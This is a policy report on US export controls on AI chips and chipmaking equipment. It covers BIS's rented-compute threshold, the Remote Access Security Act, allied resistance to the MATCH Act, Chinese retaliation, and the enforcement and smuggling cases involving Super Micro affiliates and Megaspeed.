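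Aggregate TPP measures speed, regardless of how long the chips are used. On a literal reading, an operator that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company for one afternoon exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 to the same company for three years does not. A limit on chip-hours would track the size of a training run more closely, but it would be harder for a seller to apply before delivery, when nobody knows how long each customer will rent the chips.

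The control also does not cover chips too weak for entry 3A090, however many a customer rents. It does not cover data centres inside the United States either, because their chips have never left the country, and National Law Review reads the rule's terms the same way. This control would therefore not stop a Chinese company from renting 1,000 H100s in Virginia, even if BIS prevented it from renting them in Johor.

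### Does the threshold apply per customer or in total?

The published text does not make clear whether an operator must add up the compute it provides to separate Chinese customers. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in others to compute for "companies". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as compute provided to one restricted company. WilmerHale appears to count the access of all covered companies together, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear.

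A data centre might rent 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each company would have about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they would have 12.6 million. A cautious operator will add the two together, at least until BIS clarifies the rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up computing power among the main issues for industry to raise.

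The text is clearer about operators with several sites. They must count "linked data centers" together if the centers share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the links are only digital. Three such sites that each rent 300 H100s to the same Chinese company provide 900 in total, which is over the threshold.

Chips at unconnected sites are counted separately. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten separate operators, 7,000 in all, without any operator crossing the threshold, provided the company was not the main user of any of the data centres. Chips scattered this way are poorly suited to one large training run, but they would work well for answering users' questions.

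### Checking the customer's customer

A chip seller must now obtain enough information about how the data centre screens its customers, and be able to show BIS that it has done so. The screening must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. If the data centre cannot or will not provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

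Most cloud contracts were not written for controls on rented computing power. An operator may know which company pays the bill, but not who owns that company or what its customers do. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to amend their contracts with customers, who may then have to amend the contracts with their own customers.

These further customers matter because the control also covers indirect access. BIS includes cases in which a data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but trains or helps train AI models for a D:5 company, or provides models to one. The last category could be very broad. If a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s to build a customer-service model and sells the model to a Chinese bank, a literal reading of the rule could require a licence for the data centre it rents from, although the bank never uses the chips.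 If BIS enforces the rule that way, AI companies in friendly countries may have to choose between Chinese customers and the easiest access to American chips.

Ownership checks can expose a subsidiary of a Chinese company, but they may miss a locally owned firm that secretly rents computing power on a Chinese company's behalf. To detect this, the operator would have to look at who pays the firm, who logs in and what the chips are being used for. Customers have legitimate reasons to keep their data and models private, so an operator that monitors them this way could lose business.

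BIS exempts compute used only for a "commercial recommender system" if the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest content or products, and it may not generate anything new. A Chinese video platform could rent 10,000 H100s in Malaysia to choose the next clip for each viewer, but it would lose the exemption if the system also wrote captions.

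The exemption spares a large commercial use of AI, but it is hard to police because the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model. BIS would learn the declared purpose from the report, but it would need the operator's cooperation or some technical means of checking to discover any other use.

### Does the 2018 statute cover a service?

BIS's power over dual-use exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items. WilmerHale argues that BIS now also appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide outside the United States, and that it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

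BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". That argument is good for shipments of new chips, because governments have long made exports conditional on what the recipient will do with the goods. It is weaker for the Thai operator that bought its chips two years earlier. BIS can point out that its regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The operator can reply that it is still selling computing time, and that BIS had advised since 2009 that such sales transfer nothing to the customer.

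The 90-day deadline looks even more vulnerable, since it applies even when the chips, the operator and the customer all stay the same. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences would exempt the operator from. If nothing has been transferred, the operator may not be breaking any rule by continuing, though BIS could still refuse to let it buy more chips.

The new threshold and the 2023 headquarters rule catch different cases. BIS now reads the older rule as applying if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's compute. A Chinese company that rents all 500 H100s in a small data centre stays below the new threshold of 12 million TPP, but the older rule applies on that reading. If it rents 1,000 of the 20,000 H100s in a large data centre, it exceeds the new threshold but uses only 5% of the compute.

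That reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing, which BIS did not publicly withdraw when it issued the 2023 rule. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule also moved the part of the requirement that covers the most powerful chips to a different place in the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. BIS abandoned that rule four months later. An operator that signed a Chinese customer in mid-2025 could reasonably have believed that the contract was legal.

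### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove most of the doubt about future cases by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives approved the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill would add remote access to the activities BIS can regulate under the 2018 Act, alongside exports and transfers, and would apply the rules on licences and penalties to such access.

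The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that BIS would first have to find that the use "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy. The House-passed bill would also require that congressional committees be kept informed of planned regulations and the risks they address.

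Because the bill regulates access itself, BIS would no longer need an export or transfer as the basis for a control. It could therefore also restrict Chinese companies' use of chips inside the United States, which the November rule does not cover.

The Senate received the bill on 13 January and sent it to its Banking Committee. The Senate's own version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to Mondaq's reprint of the Crowell & Moring note. A 2024 version also reached the Banking Committee, according to POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act*, but never became law. Despite bipartisan support, the new bill was still not law on 18 November 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

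BIS had supported the bill, and WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed the extra authority. A company challenging the November rule could cite that support against BIS, although agencies also ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have. Such a challenge would be difficult in any case, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from the usual procedure for contesting an agency's rules in court. A judge might first consider whether BIS has the authority when an operator contests a BIS penalty.

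### What can the host state do?

The government of the country where a data centre is located has the most direct power over it. It can inspect the site, demand customer records and make a permit or grid connection conditional on both. Ordinary domestic regulation allows this, so the government doesn't have to decide whether renting out a chip is an export.

No American ally is publicly known to have a control on cloud services that matches the November rule. The EU's listing of AI chips is of little use here because it requires a licence only when a chip leaves the EU. If a German company rents 5,000 H100s in Frankfurt to a Chinese customer, the chips stay in Frankfurt, so the EU listing does not apply, but the American rule does. Wolf said in *Kevin Wolf Testimony* that for plurilateral controls to work, allies would need to substantially expand their powers, including those to control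 services, and put more resources into licensing.

The United States can manage without matching laws abroad as long as operators everywhere want its chips. But BIS depends on sellers to collect information from operators, and on operators to tell the truth about their customers. A host government could check that information on site, though it may not want to, since Chinese customers help pay for the data centres and the checks would mainly serve an American policy. BIS is trying to change this by threatening trade measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

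Malaysia took a first step in November 2026, when its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. As far as is publicly known, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have not announced anything comparable for rented compute.

The Malaysian figures could help inspectors find missing chips. If a data centre declares 5,000 H100s but draws enough power for only 500, inspectors have a reason to visit. The figures would not show who is renting the chips, because a chip uses about the same power whether the customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. To check compliance with the American threshold, Malaysia would also need to know who the customers are, who owns them and how much compute each one uses, and it would have to decide whether to share that information with BIS.

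## Why do some allies resist, and what happens when they do not follow?

Allies resist tighter controls on China mainly because their toolmakers depend on Chinese customers and their governments worry less than Washington does about Chinese AI. If an ally keeps selling, it undercuts the American controls. The United States can offer the ally something in return, threaten it, or apply American law to the ally's machines. The MATCH Act, a bill still before Congress in early December 2026, would require the last of these.

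### The coalition problem in numbers

Suppose the United States and one ally make comparable etching machines, and each earns $3 billion a year selling them to China. If only one stops, the other takes over many of its orders (backfill) and earns another $2 billion. China still gets enough machines, so neither government gains any security. If both stop, China goes without, and the ally values the added security at S billion dollars a year. These figures are made up, but the same quantities matter in real cases.

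The table gives the ally's yearly gain or loss in billions of dollars, compared with a world in which both keep selling:

| | Ally keeps selling | Ally restricts |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps selling | 0 | −3 |
| United States restricts | +2 | S − 3 |

Once the United States restricts, the ally does better by following only if:

S − 3 > 2, so S > 5

An ally that values the added security at $6 billion gains $3 billion by following and only $2 billion by backfilling. An American promise to keep restricting is enough to bring it in, provided that it believes the promise. If the United States drops its control, the ally has lost $3 billion for nothing. With p as the probability that the United States keeps restricting, the ally should follow only if:

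3p − 3(1 − p) > 2p, so p > 0.75

So even a fairly willing ally has to be more than 75% sure that American policy will hold, which is difficult after the reversals over Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips.

If the ally values the security at $4 billion, it gains $1 billion by following and $2 billion by backfilling, so it would break a promise that covered only one year. A payment of more than $1 billion a year would change its choice, and so would a credible threat of a loss greater than that. Repetition might also help if the United States notices the backfilling and responds by dropping its own control. The ally would then earn $2 billion once instead of $1 billion every year, leaving it worse off by the third year.

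An ally that values the security at only $1 billion loses $2 billion by following, so the payment or threat has to be worth more than $4 billion a year. A payment of $4.5 billion leaves this ally $2.5 billion better off than before anyone imposed controls. If it gives in to a threat of the same size, it is $2 billion worse off. Threats are cheaper for the United States, but they give the ally a strong reason to delay and lobby.

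Chinese retaliation further raises the cost of following the controls. If retaliation costs $2 billion a year, even the ally that values the security at $6 billion gains only $1 billion by following, and it would gain more by backfilling.

*GPS-Bench* (2026) simulated chip-control coalitions, with two language models playing 13 actors around the 2022 controls, including governments, toolmakers and chipmakers. None of the 77 coalitions they formed included both the American and the Chinese side, and the toolmakers and other swing actors joined the Western bloc. When each actor had to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both sides, typically to trade weaker chips or older production technology. The models may partly have repeated history they had read about in training, and the results don't show what a reluctant ally would need to be offered to join.

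### What the toolmakers stand to lose

China's share of ASML's sales rose steeply after 2022 and has since fallen. The 2022, 2024 and 2026 figures for ASML below come from Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, and the 2025 figure from Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026). The other companies' shares come from their own accounts.

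| Company | Period | China's share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands) | 2022 | about 15% (equipment only) |
| ASML | 2024 | about 40% (equipment only) |
| ASML | 2025 | 29.1% |
| ASML | January to September 2026 | 19% |
| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Year to March 2024 | about 44% |
| Lam Research (US) | Year to June 2024 | 42% |
| Applied Materials (US) | Year to October 2024 | 37% |

Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials still depended more on China than ASML did in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that the bill put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk.

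The American shares were high because US controls had left much of the Chinese market open, especially factories that make older chips. A wider ban would therefore hurt American companies too. In October 2026, three American industry associations, including the chip-equipment group SEMI, urged Senate leaders to reconsider the export control amendments to the defence bill.

ASML's surge is hard to call backfill, because no American company makes a comparable lithography machine. Part of the surge was stockpiling. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* explains that after the 2023 deal between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, Chinese companies rushed to buy older immersion DUV machines before the Dutch government began licensing them in September 2024. Backfill is a bigger concern for etching and deposition machines, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam Research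 and Applied Materials.

An investigation led by John Moolenaar of the House committee on China found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers sold $26.2 billion of equipment to Chinese state-owned companies in 2024, up from $9.5 billion in 2022. Because the total includes the American suppliers, it is better evidence that Chinese demand grew than that allied suppliers took sales from American ones.

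The allies differ most clearly on servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still are, even machines they can no longer sell there. Chipmakers rely on servicing to keep their machines running and improve their output, so a servicing ban could affect production well before a ban on new sales would.

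### Compensation and coordination

In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026), MIT researcher Sojun Park argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies. He writes that it cannot substantially slow China's technological development without Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. According to Park, some Japanese policymakers and business leaders feared that China would retaliate and companies would lose customers when Japan agreed to restrict chipmaking equipment in 2023. He also says disputes within the Trump administration over Nvidia's sales to China have made American efforts less credible.

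Park's case for compensation is strongest for an ally that shares some of Washington's concern but loses too much by acting on it. Little of what the United States has offered so far, including License Exception IEC, would make up for lost sales.

Trade terms could be worth much more. Just Security describes a trade agreement that gives Taiwan better access to the American market and in return requires it to write the foreign direct product rule into its own export control law. Similar deals could work elsewhere, although Taiwan depends on the United States for its security in a way that the Netherlands does not. A deal with the Netherlands would also be more complicated because the EU negotiates trade agreements for all its members, while the Dutch government decides on ASML's licences.

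The STRIDE Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026, would require the State Department to seek to agree with allies on shared objectives for controls along the whole chip supply chain, including materials, design software, skilled workers, and chemicals that current controls largely miss. Just Security contrasts the act's incentives for allies with the MATCH Act's pressure on them, and sees the STRIDE Act as the start of a smaller, chip-focused successor to CoCom.

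As Just Security describes it, the STRIDE bill creates a duty to coordinate and leaves room for incentives, but the incentives would have to come from trade deals or other policies. Coordination is enough for allies that already want a common control and need assurance that others will adopt it, but an ally that expects a net financial loss also needs an incentive.

The United States also backed CoCom's controls with the Battle Act of 1951, which threatened to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that allowed exports of controlled technology to the Soviet bloc. Much of Western Europe was already receiving American aid, so the United States could make the threat simply by putting a condition on that aid.

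### How the MATCH Act would work

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. The 27 March draft would give American agencies 60 days to list the machines and Chinese factories it covers (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026). The agencies would have to include every immersion DUV machine, even those too imprecise for the common EU list.

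The agencies would ask allied supplier countries for two kinds of control. An ally would have to refuse licences to export the listed machines to anywhere in China, except to existing foreign-owned factories such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an. It would also have to stop its companies from supplying or servicing the listed Chinese factories. The draft defines servicing to include repairs, software updates, training and remote advice.

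After 150 days, the agencies would either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had complied or name those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. After that, the United States would have to extend its own controls to machines from the named countries, either directly or by restricting American parts. It could lift those controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to reimpose them if the ally later weakened its own. The law would expire after five years.

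If an ally refused to adopt controls, American rules would cover its companies' sales instead, so it would lose much of the chance to sell what American firms no longer could. Its choice would mostly be whether its own officials or American ones blocked the sales. ASML, for example, could find it hard to ignore American rules because it makes the light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego.

The text has changed since March. Lawmakers dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported. The version that Baumgartner (2026) offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a proposed addition to the House defence bill, is milder in several ways:

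| | Draft of March 2026 | House amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Sales to listed Chinese factories | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing those factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |

The Senate's version keeps the shorter deadline. If the bill became law on 20 December 2026, allies would have until 19 May 2027 under the Senate text, or until 17 August with the full extension. The House text would give them until 17 August, not counting any extension.

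Under the Senate text, the new rules would become mandatory only if American officials also found that diplomacy had failed and that more delay would materially harm national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a clash with the Netherlands could delay the rules by not making those findings.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act 36 to 8 on 22 April. Its supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, but the Senate failed that month to open debate on its version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the MATCH Act, reported that a package of amendments to the Senate bill included a stronger version of the act.

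Reiners (2026) explains in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that the MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass until November, when allegations about smuggled Nvidia chips strengthened supporters of tighter controls. On 25 November, a spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, said she expected the Act to be in the final defence bill. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said the same day that his government was working to stop it.

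Congress had still not decided on the MATCH Act in early December. On 5 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten would appeal directly to Congress. He also planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

Reiners expects that, even if the bill passes, the White House will have discretion over how aggressively to apply it. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a pro-Trump commentary by amuse on X, reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has already said his government would ask the administration not to enforce the bill if it passes. If the Dutch expect that request to succeed, the American threat loses much of its force.

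### Earlier pressure on the Netherlands

The United States has twice persuaded the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales without a law like the MATCH Act. During Trump's first term, ASML was due to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and the machine had too little American content for Washington to block the sale. American officials instead lobbied Prime Minister Mark Rutte and shared an intelligence assessment with the Dutch. The export licence lapsed and the machine never shipped.

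The second case involved two immersion DUV models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The United States first required American licences for them, although ASML builds them in the Netherlands. In September 2024 the Dutch government widened its own controls and took over the licensing. The MATCH Act would make this sequence routine, and it suggests that an ally may prefer its own restriction to an American one.

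This is weak evidence that the Dutch would accept the MATCH Act's terms, though. When they took over the licences in 2024, they gained the power to decide on each sale. The Act would leave them little to decide, because their licensing would need to have the same practical effect as American licensing. It would also cover servicing, which neither earlier case settled.

The commentary by amuse on X argues that a fixed standard would prevent a better deal. Jetten might offer to immediately stop servicing the most capable machines at a few advanced factories in return for case-by-case licensing for older machines. Under the bill, Trump might be unable to accept that offer. Supporters of a deadline can answer that the Dutch have little reason to offer anything while they expect to keep the sales.

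ChinaTalk notes that legislation would also prevent a future president from removing the controls alone. That would make American policy more predictable for a willing ally. But the bill would cover only the controls on chipmaking equipment, so the president could still approve more sales of AI chips.

### The allies' objections and the sponsors' replies

The Dutch government objects first to the claim of jurisdiction. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country is responsible for its own security and export control policy, and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Sjoerdsma said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", where ASML has its headquarters.

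The Dutch accept export controls in principle. In June 2026, Sjoerdsma told parliament that his government shared its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but preferred to assess each licence application rather than refuse exports to whole countries. The dispute is therefore mostly about who decides and how strict the controls should be.

Just Security replies that an ally would assert its sovereignty rather than surrender it by adopting its own matching control, because the American rule would then be unnecessary. That would be convincing if the ally chose the control freely, but under the MATCH Act, the US Congress would set the terms and American rules would apply if the ally refused.

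Europeans also see a different threat. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, argues that the bill needs allies who share a view of security, but that Europe's main security problem is Russia and Washington seems accommodating towards Moscow. Reiners, also writing for CEPA, adds that European governments have no interest in undermining Chinese AI, and that the EU benefits when Chinese developers compete with American ones. He notes that the EU is becoming tougher on China, but mainly to protect its own industry. In the payoff example, these governments would put a low value on S.

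Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician, complains of a double standard because Washington wants to block sales of European chipmaking machines to China while letting American companies sell AI chips there. The administration can repeat its argument that chip sales keep China dependent on American suppliers, whereas the machines let it build its own industry. The policy is coherent, but European companies lose sales under it while American companies keep theirs.

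Germany, whose companies supply ASML's optics, has also objected. The European Commission has joined the Dutch in calling for Congress to drop the bill. Critics also warn of shortages. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it needs DUV machines to expand production. The White House has reportedly asked congressional staff to spare older production. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that a ban would speed up China's development of competing machines.

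The sponsors' replies focus on security and fair competition. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without these tools China would probably be unable to make its own advanced chips "for years to come" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)). Moolenaar said the bill would create "a level playing field for US and allied toolmakers", as LatestLY reported. Supporters also fear that Chinese companies buy machines for older factories and then move them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). If so, an exemption for older production would be hard to enforce.

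A level playing field would mostly help American toolmakers, as would the new regime that Wolf proposed. The House amendment forbids officials to extend the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technology leadership relative to allied companies. That makes it harder for the sponsors to convince the Dutch that the bill is only about security.

### How China raises the price

China has several ways to punish countries and companies that restrict exports to it, and the most powerful is its hold on minerals. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its rule on chipmaking machines, China announced licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It banned their export to the United States in December 2024, the day after BIS issued its controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. In 2025, China added controls on rare earths, which are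 used in magnets, motors and many electronic parts. Reiners notes that these controls were a response to American trade actions but also hit European companies.

American controls may hurt an ally whether or not it joins them. This weakens the case for staying out, but joining can still add to the harm. Reiners expects that China would readily punish the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing machines in China, to discourage other countries from siding with Washington.

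China also penalises individual companies. In October 2025 it put TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to examine them, including Huawei's, on its "unreliable entity list" and barred Chinese organisations from working with it. A toolmaker with a large Chinese business would have much more to lose from such a listing.

Regulations that China issued in April 2026 allow its authorities to fine foreign companies, freeze their assets or restrict their trade if they help implement foreign laws that China considers improperly extraterritorial. ASML could therefore face penalties in China if it stopped servicing a Chinese factory because of an American rule, and in the United States if it continued. ASML had already warned of "conflicting regulations and legal liabilities" in its 2025 annual report.

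A Dutch law would reduce this risk, since a Dutch company that obeys it is not enforcing another country's law abroad. This gives the Netherlands a practical reason to adopt its own control if it expects the United States to impose one anyway. China could still retaliate through minerals or other trade.

### The suspended affiliates rule

The United States has itself given way to Chinese pressure. On 29 September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. Until then, a legally separate subsidiary was generally free of its parent's restrictions. The rule extended those restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly.

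National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies that own 30% and 20% of a third. Their combined stake is 50%, so the rule covers the third company. If the owners' restrictions differ, the stricter ones apply, even if they come from the smaller owner. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of its customer, but doesn't know how much, must find out or apply for a licence.

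The rule also affected companies in allied countries. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which is on the Entity List. The day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government moved to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, citing concerns about its management. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and European carmakers faced shortages.

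On 9 October 2025, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. They would have required a Chinese licence for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. This copied the extraterritorial approach of the American rules.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* explains that the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year and China would suspend its rare earth restrictions in return. China also let exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants resume. The United States had issued the Affiliates Rule less than six weeks earlier to close a loophole in the Entity List.

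The commentary by amuse on X counts this as a success because the president got minerals and car chips in return. But an ally that had copied the rule in October would have had to drop it or enforce it alone in November. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that such controls work only as long as Washington is willing to maintain them.

In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce until 10 January 2027. BIS extended the suspension to the same date and has not said whether it will change the rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the rule will take effect in January, possibly only weeks after Congress decides on the MATCH Act.

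## How are the controls enforced, and how many chips get through?

Sellers and BIS can check an AI chip sale before the chips ship. Afterwards, BIS depends heavily on foreign governments for help finding out where they went. It has few inspectors abroad. Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally, but the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024. In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring a way to verify where exported AI chips are.

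### From the sale to the courtroom

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company wants 100 servers with eight H100s each. It can buy them from a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro, or from one of many small resellers, which buy from a few large distributors.

The seller makes the first check. BIS guidance requires it to ask questions when there is a "red flag", such as an order that doesn't fit the customer's business. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a reseller sells the chips on, unless they know that the reseller plans to divert them. The reseller is liable under US law even if it is foreign, though BIS may struggle to obtain its records.

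If the sale needs a licence, BIS reviews the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. They can refuse it or attach conditions, but they rely a good deal on what the applicant tells them about the customer.

An exporter shipping from the United States files an electronic record of the goods and their recipient, which both BIS and US customs can see. A server assembled in Taiwan and shipped straight to Malaysia never passes through US customs, although US export law covers it. Taiwanese customs officers check it on the way out and Malaysian officers on the way in, each under their own country's law.

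After delivery, BIS can ask to inspect the site. American officers have no police powers in Malaysia, so they need the host government's cooperation. They also need to know which chips should be there. BIS has licence applications and export filings, which show what a company shipped over time, but its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centres with "validated end-user" status have to keep such logs and report to BIS twice a year.

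If BIS finds that a foreign company has violated the controls, it can fine the company up to twice the value of the transaction or cut it off from American exports. The Justice Department handles criminal cases, which carry up to 20 years in prison, but it must first secure the extradition of any defendant who is abroad.

### Inspectors and budget

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2025 for all its work, including licensing. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave BIS short of resources. In 2024 BIS had fewer than 600 staff, with about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. According to CNAS, one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia.

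BIS reported more than 1,500 end-use checks in 2023, then a record, covering every kind of controlled product. If its officers abroad had done them all, each officer would have averaged more than two checks a week, in a region that might include a dozen countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* concludes that these constraints have made a crackdown on chip smuggling "almost impossible". Prosecutors have nevertheless brought several large cases.

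### Two prosecutions

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. One was a co-founder of the company, Bloomberg Government reported in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that the conspirators set up non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, in place of servers they had already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. An inspector who only counted machines and read labels could have missed the substitution.

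The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes another case from that month, in which two Americans and a Chinese national allegedly plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, roughly the price of an eight-chip server, so the 600 items were probably servers, and the alleged plot may have involved about 4,800 chips.

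By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the Department of Justice (2026). The department also reported an eighteen-fold rise in penalties compared with the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export control cases, not only those involving chips.

### Megaspeed

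Megaspeed is a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. It spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly re-exported them to China or made them available to Chinese companies, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Thairath Online, citing Bloomberg, reported that Megaspeed's imports were worth many thousands of times its cash on hand, and that it had not explained who paid for them. Megaspeed denies all the allegations.

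The legal questions differ for each alleged activity. Under the headquarters rule, Megaspeed's suppliers needed a licence if its ultimate parent was Chinese. If Megaspeed was independent, it could buy the chips without one but could not send them on to China. Renting them to Chinese customers seemed legal for most of this period.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed together and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments published this timeline on 17 November 2026, after reports of personal ties between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive drew attention to the case. Business Today's *US launches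 criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that they announced no charges against her or the company.

In that timeline, the first restriction on Megaspeed was Nvidia's own refusal to sell, which came months after officials noticed suspicious activity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China (The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that the department delayed despite repeated national security warnings (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*). If they are right, more inspectors would not have solved the problem.

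*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found Nvidia Blackwell servers at a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to Huang. Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a Malaysian customer it did not name. This suggests that someone diverted the servers, but it does not establish who.

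### How many chips reach China?

CNAS's central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips. The researchers worked largely from press reports of smuggling, and had to make assumptions about the trade that nobody had reported. At the server price in the March case, that many chips would have cost:

140,000 ÷ 8 × $283,000 ≈ $5 billion

The prosecutors' figure of "billions of dollars" is on a similar scale, but it covers more than one year and may include chips that never arrived. It makes the lowest estimates look less likely but doesn't confirm the central one.

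At the low end of the range, smugglers would have supplied 10,000 chips in total, fewer than the 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1. The high end of 300,000 would be enough for almost 19 clusters of that size, though the chips would have been spread among many buyers.

Press reports can lead to overcounting, since two articles may describe the same shipment and a dealer who offers 1,000 chips may not have them. They can lead to undercounting too, since reporters may never learn of some smuggling networks. Chip counts also give an old A100 the same weight as a new B200, which has about seven times the TPP.

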